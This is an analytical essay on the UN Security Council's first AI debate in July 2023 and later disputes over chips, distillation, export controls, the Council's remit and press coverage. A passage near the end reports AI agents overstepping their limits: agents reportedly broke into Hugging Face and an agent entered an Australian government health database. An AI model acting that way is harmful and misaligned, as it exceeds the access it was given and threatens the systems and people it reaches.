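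This gives Zhang's complaint more force than it had in 2023. He said the controls harmed "other countries", but at the time they mainly harmed China. Now a Brazilian or Indonesian company with no Chinese connection has to wait for an American official's approval. Such companies may still get licences, and smuggling is a real problem, but Brazil and Indonesia are among the developing countries whose access to AI both governments had promised to improve.

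China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen two days later but left the disputes over chips and export controls unsettled. They have found it easier to talk about AI safety. In September they had agreed to set up a channel for this, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

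### The accusation of copying

Besides obtaining chips, a developer can catch up through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of questions and training a weaker model on the answers. The developer can thus acquire some of the stronger model's skill without paying for all the research and computing behind it.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build rival models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. In the Reuters story *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026),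 an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one of several causes.

Nobody outside the companies can easily settle that argument. If the American official is right, the chip controls have been less effective than Washington hoped, because Chinese developers used a chatbot to obtain part of what they could not produce with their own chips. China's progress would also have depended more on access to American technology than its government suggests.

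### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The controls would exempt technology that is already public and set a simpler procedure for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

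This is hard to reconcile with Zhang's speech. He had told the Council that China firmly opposed countries that "artificially create technological barriers", and requiring a licence to export a model creates such a barrier. Preventing misuse is also the kind of reason he had called a pretext when others gave it. China could reply that he objected only to malicious obstruction and that its own controls are for safety, a justification the United States also gives for its chip controls.

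Zhang condemned other countries for imposing export controls, but China already imposed its own on a smaller scale. In 2020 it restricted exports of the kind of algorithm that recommends videos on TikTok, just as Trump was trying to force the app's Chinese owner to sell its American business. On 3 July 2023, two weeks before Zhang spoke, it announced controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

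The draft fits his speech better on access for poorer countries. Chinese companies publish the best AI models that are free to download, and the exemption for public technology would keep those unrestricted. A university in Maputo could keep using them if it had the computers and the electricity. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the university would need a licence from Beijing to run one on its own machines. Exporters already have to register sales of the listed technologies in advance while the ministry prepares the final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

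## The dispute over the Council's own role

The day before the meeting, Security Council Report expected members to disagree over whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. They did, although none tried to stop the discussion. Russia doubted that AI in general was a matter of peace and security. Brazil and Ghana accepted that it could be, but wanted all the UN's member states to lead the work on it. Switzerland, Malta, Albania and the United States each described something useful the Council could do.

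### Russia's objection

According to the UN Security Council's record, Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy said that the choice of the Council as the venue was "not obvious to us". He complained that Britain's concept note gave no concrete arguments for an organic link between AI and international peace and security, "at least not yet", and merely listed technological trends that could apply to any field. He wanted experts to work out first what the risks were and how serious they were, which he thought would probably take years. Some experts had already started this work in the Geneva weapons talks and in a General Assembly working group on the security of information technology.

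He had a point, since much of the note concerned what AI might do. But it also listed cyberattacks and the design of weapons of mass destruction, which are security matters.

The Council has never required an organic link. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, and in 2020 it said that Covid-19 was likely to endanger them (Security Council Report, *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change*, 2026). A virus has no more natural connection with war than a computer program has, yet Russia voted for both resolutions. Polyanskiy would have had a stronger argument if he had pointed out that those resolutions responded to particular outbreaks, whereas nobody had brought the Council a particular AI emergency in July 2023.

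Russia's own record weakens his warning about duplicating other bodies' work. In 2018 the Assembly set up two groups on the security of information technology, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. Their mandates were broadly similar, and they ran at the same time for two years. The Russian group was open to every state while the American one was a small panel of experts, so having both did add something. The Council could add something too, because unlike a working group it can impose sanctions and change a peacekeeping mission's orders.

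### What the chatbot said

Polyanskiy called the AI system he had consulted "the primary source", but did not say which one it was. Its reply began by saying that AI could pose certain threats to international peace and security but could also have a positive impact. Three points followed:

1. People could use AI to create powerful cyberweapons, automate attacks and get round existing defences.
2. Autonomous weapons might use force without direct human involvement, which could have unpredictable results and make conflicts worse.
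3. People could use AI to spread disinformation, which would add to social and political tensions.

Polyanskiy concluded that attempts to draw a general connection between AI and threats to peace were "somewhat artificial", and said that AI agreed with him. But the AI reply he had read out supported the opposite conclusion, since all three of its points were threats and it did not return to the positive impact it had mentioned. Britain could have used the same text to justify holding the meeting.

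He may have been joking, since the pun on "artificial" works in Russian too. He may also have meant that a chatbot will produce three tidy points linking AI to anything, which would fit his complaint about the concept note, but he did not say so. Even a reply that supported him would have been poor evidence, because a chatbot builds its answers from patterns in what people have written and has no inside knowledge of how AI affects wars. A slightly different question might also have produced a different answer.

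Polyanskiy also weakened his own argument later in the speech by saying that his accusations about American spies and social networks were as important to discuss as the issues Britain had raised. If he believed that AI was letting through calls to kill Russians, he was describing a threat that the Council could reasonably examine.

### ChatGPT's paragraph and Mozambique's assurance

Brazil's Sérgio França Danese had already opened his statement with a paragraph written by ChatGPT. It praised AI's potential for "bolstering our global security architecture", listed autonomous weapons, cyberthreats and inequality as challenges, and expressed hope for a comprehensive understanding of the risks and opportunities. He said the paragraph showed how sophisticated such tools had become, despite its "conceptual imprecisions".

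He did not say what the imprecisions were. One may have been the emphasis, because ChatGPT's paragraph began with AI's value to security and he then argued against seeing AI mainly in those terms. Otherwise the paragraph was general enough to have opened almost any speech that morning.

Manuel Gonçalves of Mozambique thought it important to disclose that only humans had written his speech, because machines were coming close to doing things that only people had been able to do. His listeners could not verify this. Two days later, OpenAI withdrew its tool for detecting AI-written text because it was too inaccurate.

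### Why Brazil and Ghana preferred the Assembly

França Danese argued that companies and researchers had developed AI mostly for civilian purposes, and that its peaceful uses would probably change societies the most. He therefore thought it premature to view AI primarily as a matter of peace and security, and warned the Council not to "overly securitize" it by concentrating the discussion there. Securitizing a subject means treating it chiefly as a threat, which tends to favour secrecy, restrictions and decisions by a few powerful states. He considered the Assembly the best forum for a structured, long-term discussion because every country belongs to it.

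Brazil's representative understated the military's part in the history of AI, since the US defence department paid for much of the early research, but he was right about the chatbots of 2023. His worry about treating AI as a security issue looks quite reasonable now that Brazilian companies need American licences to buy advanced AI chips. However, the United States imposed that rule on its own, so keeping AI out of the Security Council would not have protected Brazil from it.

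Harold Agyeman of Ghana said that drawing up principles for AI "should not be the preserve of the Security Council", because the rest of the UN's members had an equal stake. He added that it would be hard to limit AI without global consensus. A company that dislikes one country's rules can move its work to a country that never agreed to them. Agyeman also wanted businesses and universities to take part, since they were doing much of the development.

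This is a strong argument about who should write general rules. The Council has 15 members and the UN has 193, so 178 governments had no say in the debate. Any rules the Council imposed would bind them all, while the five permanent members could veto any they disliked.

The Assembly has its own weaknesses. It first took up the security of information technology in 1998, at Russia's suggestion, but the experts it appointed did not set out their eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour until 2015. If work on AI took as long, counting from 2023, governments would agree on basic norms in about 2040.

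A wide membership does not guarantee consensus either. On 25 November 2026 one of the Assembly's committees approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Fewer than half of the states that took part supported it, even though it covered only non-military uses, where agreement should be easier. It still passed, whereas an American veto could have blocked it in the Council.

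### The case for the Council

Switzerland's Pascale Baeriswyl said the Council had a responsibility to "proactively monitor" AI and the threat it might pose to peace. Malta's Vanessa Frazier said the Council had "an important anticipatory role" and wanted it to deal with threats in good time. Albania's Ferit Hoxha said the need to monitor and assess AI's risks gave the Council a role. Jeffrey DeLaurentis of the United States said the Council already had experience with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. He said his country welcomed more discussion of "when and how to take action" against governments or others who misused AI.

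The case for a Council role rests largely on speed and power. The Council can meet at a few hours' notice, and members who have thought about AI beforehand should make fewer mistakes in a crisis. The Council also has tools it could adapt without a new treaty. For example, its freeze on the assets of al-Qaida and Islamic State has covered web hosting since at least 2015, and members could make clear that the freeze also covers rented computing power for AI.

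But none of the four said who would do the monitoring. Ambassadors and their staff are rarely computer scientists, and no member had taken up Zeng's idea of an expert working group. In September 2026, *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, still listed the lack of regular access to technical expertise first among five gaps in the Council's ability to deal with AI. It also found that the Council struggled to use its existing methods to establish who was responsible for harm involving AI.

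The centre considered a new Council body unrealistic because the permanent members would not agree to one. It recommended regular briefings and better use of the experts who already monitor sanctions and other matters for the Council. That March, Security Council Report had suggested an informal group of experts on technology. Either approach would need few resources and would at least give members experts to consult.

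### Where the two sides overlapped

França Danese did not want the Council to ignore AI. He said it should "remain vigilant and ready to respond to any incidents", and called the briefing a good start. Baeriswyl, for her part, wanted the Council to take its lead from the Assembly on the law. Set side by side, most of the positions are compatible:

| Member | What the Council should do | What others should do |
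|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Respond to incidents involving AI | Hold the long-term discussion in the Assembly |
| Ghana | Support digital technology in peacekeeping | Agree on principles among all UN members |
| Switzerland | Monitor threats and encourage UN missions to use AI | Develop the legal framework in the Assembly |
| United States | Discuss how to act against misuse | Work through other UN bodies and with companies |
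| Russia | Nothing specific | Continue expert talks in specialised bodies |

Apart from Russia, these members broadly accepted that all states should write the general rules and that the Council should handle particular dangers. They differed over how early the Council should start. Brazil stressed responding to incidents, while Switzerland and Malta wanted the Council to look for dangers in advance. The difference is small in practice, because the Council needs some preparation to be ready to respond.

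Past cyber incidents suggest that Brazil's approach could work, but only to a limited extent. In March 2020 members discussed a large cyberattack on Georgia in a closed session, under "any other business". Russia denied responsibility and the Council took no action. In September 2024 Lebanon asked for an emergency meeting after communication devices exploded across the country, killing civilians. It blamed a cyber operation. The Council met formally. Russia took part and encouraged Lebanon to use a directory of official contacts that the Assembly's working group had created for such incidents. Russia evidently finds it easier to discuss a technology in the Council when the case is specific and Russia is not accused.

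### AI in the UN's own peace work

Members were more comfortable with the UN using AI as a tool. Guterres said people were increasingly using it to identify patterns of violence and monitor ceasefires. Japan's minister wanted it for early warning, for checking that states carried out sanctions, and for countering disinformation about peacekeepers. He also suggested that AI could make the Council's own decision-making more efficient, but did not explain how. France expected AI to make peacekeepers safer.

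Baeriswyl described the most concrete project, a tool that would use AI to help analysts. The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich was building a prototype for the UN Crisis and Operations Centre, which follows emergencies around the world, to explore what AI could do for peacekeeping, especially in protecting civilians and peacekeepers. She did not say how the prototype had performed.

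Some of the praise for AI was too generous. Gabon's representative credited it with making UN missions more effective and gave drones, night vision and geolocation as examples, all of which can work without AI.

Early warning depends on records that missions already keep. Since 2015, peacekeepers have logged attacks and other incidents in a database called SAGE. A newer system, Unite Aware, which the UN first tested in the Central African Republic in 2019, puts those reports on a map with patrol plans, images and video. AI could compare the latest reports with what happened before earlier attacks and flag a district where the same pattern seems to be forming. An officer could then decide whether to send a patrol.

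The results can only be as good as the reports. A village with no patrols and no telephone signal produces very few reports, so the software may show it as peaceful when it is the place in most danger. Commanders would have to treat a lack of reports as missing information rather than a sign of safety.

Ceasefire monitoring is easier for software in one respect, because it does not require prediction. The software can compare two satellite or drone pictures of the same stretch of front line and mark a new trench or a row of vehicles for an analyst to check. But it cannot determine whether a local commander was disobeying orders, or persuade his government to withdraw him.

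By March 2026 the UN was still moving cautiously, according to Security Council Report. Headquarters staff had tested Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The mission in Cyprus was building a tool to search its historical records, and the mission in the Central African Republic was developing an AI agent to help with analysis. These tools may save time, but they are far from being able to predict massacres.

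Even this kind of AI is less welcome than the July 2023 debate suggested. At the Council's 2021 debate on technology and peacekeeping, China argued that missions should consult the host country before using technology for surveillance. A government at war with rebels may not want UN drones photographing its soldiers. In 2024, an early draft of a Council statement on science mentioned using scientific advances to improve peace operations and early warning, but the passage was removed at one member's request.

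### Did AI make Libya more peaceful?

Agyeman gave the only example of AI helping to bring peace to a particular country. He said that using it to gauge Libyans' reactions to policies had "facilitated the peace", and cited Libya's improved ranking in the 2022 Global Peace Index as evidence. The Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian think tank, compiles the index, which ranks 163 countries on 23 measures, including deaths in conflict, murders and arms imports.

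He was almost certainly referring to the "digital dialogues" held by the UN mission in Libya. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, told the Council in May 2022 that each had more than 1,000 participants. People typed answers to the mediators' questions on their phones or computers and said whether they agreed with a sample of other people's answers. The software used those ratings to estimate how much support each view had in the whole group. A mediator could therefore learn within a session what a thousand Libyans thought, including women and others who rarely took part in the negotiations.

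That is an advantage over asking a few dozen politicians. But the participants needed an internet connection and had chosen to take part, so they were not a representative sample of the population. The software also could not make the armed groups respect the opinions it measured.

Libya moved up the index in 2022, but that doesn't mean the dialogues were the reason. The two main sides had signed a ceasefire in October 2020, after a long assault on Tripoli failed, and a unity government took office the following March. Fewer people were dying in battle, which would have improved Libya's score even without the online consultations. A country can also climb a ranking because others have become more violent.

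The ranking is a poor measure of mediation in any case. The mediators had been working towards a national election in December 2021, which did not take place, and by the time the index came out Libya again had two rival governments. Better evidence would be a proposal that the mediators changed because of what participants told them and that the parties then accepted, but Agyeman did not mention one.

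### The argument since 2023

The Council returned to AI in a briefing in December 2024, which the American secretary of state chaired (UN Security Council, *9821st meeting*, 2024), and in an open debate in September 2025. Neither meeting produced a text, and there is no sign that the Council had adopted one devoted to AI by December 2026. The closest was the October 2024 presidential statement on science, which Switzerland drafted. In early December 2026 the Council adopted a resolution on protecting hospitals in war, its first to address the humanitarian effects of new military technology, with the United States and Russia abstaining (Massoud, *UN adopts resolution to protect hospitals in war zones*, 2026).

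Members still disagreed about the Council's role. Russia repeated its doubts in September 2025. At the same debate, the United States opposed centralised control of AI, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. On 23 September 2026, France convened ministers for the Council's first meeting on frontier AI safety. It argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI was making dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

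The American position had changed a good deal since DeLaurentis welcomed discussion of when and how to act. It also differed from Russia's, because Russia wanted to send the subject to other UN bodies and Kratsios's warning applied to those bodies as well. Guterres was still pointing members towards the Assembly's work. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Council on 24 November to use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to build cooperation, although neither is allowed to deal with military questions.

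Britain had weaker evidence in 2023 than France had when it held its meeting. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia and the United States are allies, so there was little danger of a crisis. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese or Russian government system, officials there might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack.

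## How the meeting was reported and judged

The meeting consisted of two hours of speeches and produced no decision, so journalists had to choose what to lead with. Reuters began with China and the United States, the Associated Press with Clark, and The New York Times with Guterres's call for regulation. All three choices were reasonable, but some of what the press published does not match the Security Council's verbatim record.

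### The runaway horse

The first sentence of the Reuters story paired China's view that AI should not become a "runaway horse" with the American warning against using it to censor or repress people. Global News in Canada ran the story as *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023), with Guterres's phrase "very serious consequences" in the headline, and the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong ran it as *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. Readers of the same text could therefore have formed different impressions of who dominated the meeting.

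Zhang Jun spoke in Chinese, and the official translation describes AI as "running away from us like a wild horse". He was probably using a common Chinese idiom about a horse that has slipped its reins. Reuters's "runaway" fits that idiom better than "wild", because the idiom implies that the horse was once under control.

Global News covered the United States and China unevenly. It ran DeLaurentis's accusation about repression in full, but reported Zhang's remark about horses and left out his complaint about "technological hegemony". According to Lokmat Times' *UN Security Council holds first meeting on AI threats* (2023), CNN reported both accusations and suggested that DeLaurentis might have meant China's surveillance of ethnic minorities. Reuters shortened Cleverly's warning about weapons of mass destruction to "a quest for weapons", which is much less alarming.

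### Clark and the word "solely"

Clark said that governments could not leave AI development "solely to private-sector actors". AP's headline, which ClickOrlando and The Independent also used, was that an executive had told the Council "big tech can't be trusted to guarantee AI safety", which Clark did not say. Voice of America's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quoted his sentence with "solely" in it.

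The word leaves companies a large part in developing AI. Clark wanted governments involved because nobody fully understood these systems and there was no agreed way to test them. It is fair to conclude that a company could not guarantee safety, but "can't be trusted" also suggests that companies might lie, which Clark did not allege. He hoped that better tests would let them "earn the trust of the world", a remark AP also quoted.

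AP's account also made Clark's criticism of AI companies read like an attack on Anthropic's larger rivals. AP said that he says Anthropic "bends over backwards" to make its chatbot safe, a claim that was not in his speech. In the speech, he had counted Anthropic's own Claude among the products of "corporate interests".

Press coverage also altered Guterres's warnings. AP applied his phrase "horrific levels of death and destruction" to generative AI, but he had been talking about the malicious use of AI systems in general. His remarks about generative AI in that passage concerned disinformation and hate speech. AP's readers could easily have concluded that he expected chatbots to cause mass killing.

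### A quotation from outside the chamber

Voice of America quoted Clark carefully but other speakers less so. It quoted Cleverly as saying that "global cooperation will be vital", words that do not appear in the record and may have come from a statement his office issued. It also dropped "Moore's law" from a remark by the United Arab Emirates' minister, Omran Sharaf, which left AI "outpacing at breakneck speed" with no object for the verb. Sharaf had said that AI was outpacing Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months.

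The British press concentrated on Cleverly. Wingate (2023), in *Cleverly calls for global cooperation at first UN Security Council meeting*, led with him in a story time-stamped 4.22 p.m. in London, which was 11.22 a.m. in New York. The meeting had almost an hour left, so Russia's representative, who spoke last, had almost certainly not begun speaking. On television, ITV News' *The UK wants to work with China on AI* (2023) reported on British cooperation with China despite security concerns, and covered a question to Cleverly about Britain's new migration law, which UN officials had criticised.

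### The New York Times and the watchdog

The New York Times made Guterres's proposed body its main news. The text, which was republished in India as Deccan Herald's *UN officials urge regulation of artificial intelligence*, differs from the record on several points:

| Subject | The newspaper's account | The verbatim record |
|---|---|---|
| The new body | A watchdog to "regulate, monitor and enforce" | A body to support governments and administer "internationally agreed mechanisms" |
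| China | Zhang resisted a set of global laws | Zhang wanted common guiding principles alongside national systems |
| Weapons treaty | A ban on AI in automated weapons | A ban on weapons without human control "and which" cannot comply with humanitarian law |
| The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Someone brought it up | No speaker mentioned it |

Fox News also called the body a watchdog, but Guterres did not use the words "watchdog" or "enforce". The label had some basis, because in June he had favoured an agency modelled on the one for atomic energy. But he told the Council that the body might equally be modelled on the climate panel, which has never enforced anything. The newspaper wrote that the new agency would regulate AI much as others oversee "aviation, climate and nuclear energy", which wrongly implied that the climate panel has regulatory powers.

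The word "enforce" also made the proposal sound more like what Russia opposed. A government might welcome a source of experts but could well refuse an agency that punished it.

Fakhrizadeh was an Iranian nuclear scientist whom Israel killed near Tehran in November 2020. The newspaper did not name the person who mentioned him, and the remark may have come from an interview. His killing would have been a poor example of what Guterres wanted to ban because, according to the newspaper's 2021 account, a person fired the machine gun by satellite link and AI corrected the aim for the delay in the signal.

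The story also quoted Rebecca Willett, who directs AI at the University of Chicago's Data Science Institute. She wanted the people who design AI systems to be held accountable for them, with "international repercussions" if a company in one country did serious damage in another. No member had proposed such penalties. The closest was Zhang, who wanted leading companies to make clear who was responsible for what.

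The digest in Lokmat Times repeated the details about the watchdog and its enforcement powers, and the claim that most diplomats endorsed "a global governing mechanism". A notice below the text stated that no editor had reviewed it. The digest also quoted Guterres's tweet about the meeting, in which he asked for common measures on transparency, accountability and oversight but did not mention a new body.

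### Ten missing countries

The Reuters, AP, New York Times and Voice of America stories all omit the same ten of the Council's fifteen members: France and every elected member except the United Arab Emirates. This gap is more serious than any misquotation. AP quoted only one government, Britain's.

As a result, the coverage left out some of the most interesting arguments. Ecuador had called for binding law, while Brazil and Ghana had argued that the General Assembly should lead. Journalists had limited space and good reason to favour countries with vetoes or large AI companies, but their stories did not mention that some governments welcomed the discussion and still doubted that the Council should run it.

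The UN's own summary mentioned more speakers, but its headline, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, was misleading because it attributed this view to "speakers" in general. Guterres and Sharaf wanted urgency, but Polyanskiy and Brazil's representative were much more cautious.

### What UNA-UK had expected

Campaigners judged the meeting by what they had hoped it would do about weapons. When UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, asked Ambassador Woodward about the meeting beforehand, she said the "two big areas of concern" would be autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons, according to UNA-UK's *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023). In its notice *First UN meeting on the threats of artificial intelligence*, the IET, a British engineering body, also expected the meeting to focus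 on these two risks, though it wrongly expected the meeting to take place in Britain.

UNA-UK complained that Cleverly had mentioned accountability for battlefield decisions only briefly and had not named autonomous weapons. Both points are correct according to the record. It could also have complained that he did not name nuclear weapons, since he spoke only of deterrence, strategic stability and weapons of mass destruction.

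In Woodward's defence, she had described what "we" would be looking at, which could mean the whole Council. Guterres, Zeng Yi and several members discussed both subjects. But Britain's concept note had given more attention to disinformation and cyberattacks, so Woodward seems to have told a group that campaigns on weapons what it most wanted to hear.

UNA-UK also called Russia's complaint about duplicated work "a common tactic used to stifle progress". The charge is persuasive on weapons, because Russia could block an agreement in the Geneva talks it was defending. It is less persuasive on AI in general, because Brazil and Malta had also praised the working group on information security that Polyanskiy cited, and nobody accused them of stalling.

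UNA-UK thought the Geneva talks had reached a dead end and hoped Britain would take autonomous weapons to the General Assembly that autumn. Austria did so instead, and Britain voted for its resolution. Experts at the Geneva talks did agree on a text in September 2026, but the decision on a treaty then failed for lack of consensus, much as the charity had feared.

### Smaller proposals from outside experts

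Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, told the BBC after the meeting that states should concentrate on banning AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons. The OWP, the Organization for World Peace's website, reported his advice and agreed, arguing that such a ban had a better chance of success than a grand new agency.

Aguirre's organization, the Future of Life Institute, was already campaigning on this. Its newsletter for that month, *Hollywood Talks AI*, promoted a short film set in 2032 in which the United States and China have built AI into their nuclear command systems to give commanders better information and more time, but events move too fast for people to control. The newsletter reported Guterres's remarks on nuclear and autonomous weapons without comment and did not mention the body he had proposed.

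Later events partly support Aguirre. Presidents Biden and Xi made their joint statement on nuclear weapons in 2024, while no agency exists. But the statement did not cover AI that sorts warnings, which his ban would have covered. Aguirre evidently saw this gap, as he wrote in a 2025 foreword for the Future of Life Institute that thorny questions remained about "how crucial information is aggregated and provided to leaders".

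The Simon Institute, a think tank that tries to influence UN policy, published recommendations in the same month as the meeting. It advised against "hurried moves and rushed proposals for new institutions", according to The OWP. In 2024, Guterres's advisory body reached a similar conclusion about creating a new agency. The UN has moved slowly since then, and even the modest scientific panel did not meet until March 2026.

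Simon Cleobury (2023), in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, thought a comprehensive treaty on military AI was unlikely and any new agreement would be slow. He suggested that the leading military users of AI declare, separately or together, that people would remain responsible for decisions. The Council could then endorse these "negative AI assurances" in a resolution.

The name recalls nuclear powers' promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none. In 1995 the Council adopted a resolution taking note of such promises by all five permanent members. This method avoids the veto because no government has to accept more than it has already offered. But each government would write its own promise, and one that wanted to keep its options open could use very loose wording. Biden and Xi's statement was a joint declaration of roughly this kind, but it covered only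 nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that the Council endorsed it.

### Did the members agree?

Two summaries of the meeting seem to contradict each other. Glenn (2023), in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, wrote that "essentially all countries" wanted an international system to share AI's benefits and prevent its dangers. Jerome Glenn heads the Millennium Project, which studies the future, and he thought every member except Russia had seemed to endorse a UN framework. The OWP instead described the permanent members' reaction to the proposed agency as "muted". The speeches show what each member wanted for AI in general, leaving weapons aside:

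| What they asked for | Members |
|---|---|
| Binding law, or a framework with controls | Ecuador, Gabon |
| Shared principles, standards or rules | Albania, China, France, Ghana, Japan, Malta, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom |
| A treaty if evidence of existential risk emerged | Mozambique |
| Global coordination through the UN | Brazil |
| Voluntary guidelines and cooperation with companies | United States |
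| Agreement among sovereign states, with no supranational body | Russia |

Glenn was right that most governments wanted something international, but the word "system" is loose enough to cover both Ecuador's binding law and Cleverly's four principles. Glenn was wrong to count the United States among the supporters of a UN framework. DeLaurentis was willing to discuss AI at the UN, but the rules he described were American and voluntary. The New York Times made a similar mistake when it reported majority support for a "governing mechanism" as well as for rules.

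The OWP was also right, because no permanent member welcomed the agency. No elected member did either.

The OWP's evidence was weaker than its conclusion. It wrote that China firmly opposed any action that would obstruct technological development, which sounds like hostility to regulation. In the meeting record, Zhang opposed rich countries obstructing other countries' technology, a complaint about American policy. The site also left out his remark that many of Guterres's proposals "deserve our study". For Russia, it quoted Polyanskiy's doubts about the Council as a venue, although his flat rejection of supranational bodies would have been much stronger evidence.

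Glenn pointed out that speakers rarely distinguished present AI from the much more capable systems that might follow, or explained why those might need different rules. A law against fake videos, for example, would do nothing about a system that nobody could switch off. He also reported that a colleague, Paul Werbos, thought the discussion had been far better than the UN's meetings on the Global Digital Compact.

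Other parts of his summary are inaccurate or doubtful. He wrote that several nations wanted to take AI governance to the Summit of the Future, but France was the only member to mention it. He said nobody had brought up government AI programmes, although Zhang had described China's national plan of 2017. He thought cybercriminals might join the race for advanced AI because they make several trillion dollars a year, but figures of that size are usually estimates of victims' losses, which far exceed what the criminals earn.

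Glenn's reading of Russia has held up better. He thought Russia was worried that the West would control any global regulator, which Polyanskiy had implied but not stated. At the Council's next AI briefing, in December 2024, Russia warned against imposing Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

### The meeting in later research

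During the meeting, Cleverly called it "historic". Scholars seem to have written little about it since, and they tend to mention it only as an event in a chronology. Natorski's 2025 chapter on how governments cooperate over AI lists it in a row of a table, recording two experts and no vote.

Natorski finds that governments describe AI as the start of a new era, as inevitable, and as a source of both promise and danger. He draws his examples from agreed texts such as the Bletchley declaration, but his argument also fits the Council speeches well. France called AI the revolution of the century. Ecuador said the question could not be whether to support its development. China and Switzerland both called it a double-edged sword, and Britain had put "opportunities and risks" in the meeting's title.

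The second of these ideas may explain why nobody in the chamber proposed a pause in training, even for discussion, although the Future of Life Institute's open letter had called for one that March. Governments that regard a technology as inevitable will argue about how to manage it rather than whether to build it.

The debate gives less support to Natorski's argument that the idea of a new era leads governments to think past solutions no longer apply. Switzerland, Albania and the United Arab Emirates all told the Council that existing international law covered AI, and Sharaf added only that states might need new ways of applying it.

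Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting* calls the debate a "landmark session" in a summary that an AI system wrote for a project on ten Council meetings. The page warns that it may contain errors and advises readers to check the official record. The praise should carry little weight, since language models use words like "landmark" very freely.

Analysts have since turned to the Council's later meetings. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes a major UN effort to assess the technology and consider curbs on it, and begins with the meetings of September 2025. The Stimson Center concluded from that month's Council debate that members had raised so many different issues that they needed to narrow their focus to do more. Speakers in July 2023 had also raised a wide range of issues, from nuclear weapons to the price of smartphones, in a 130-minute meeting.
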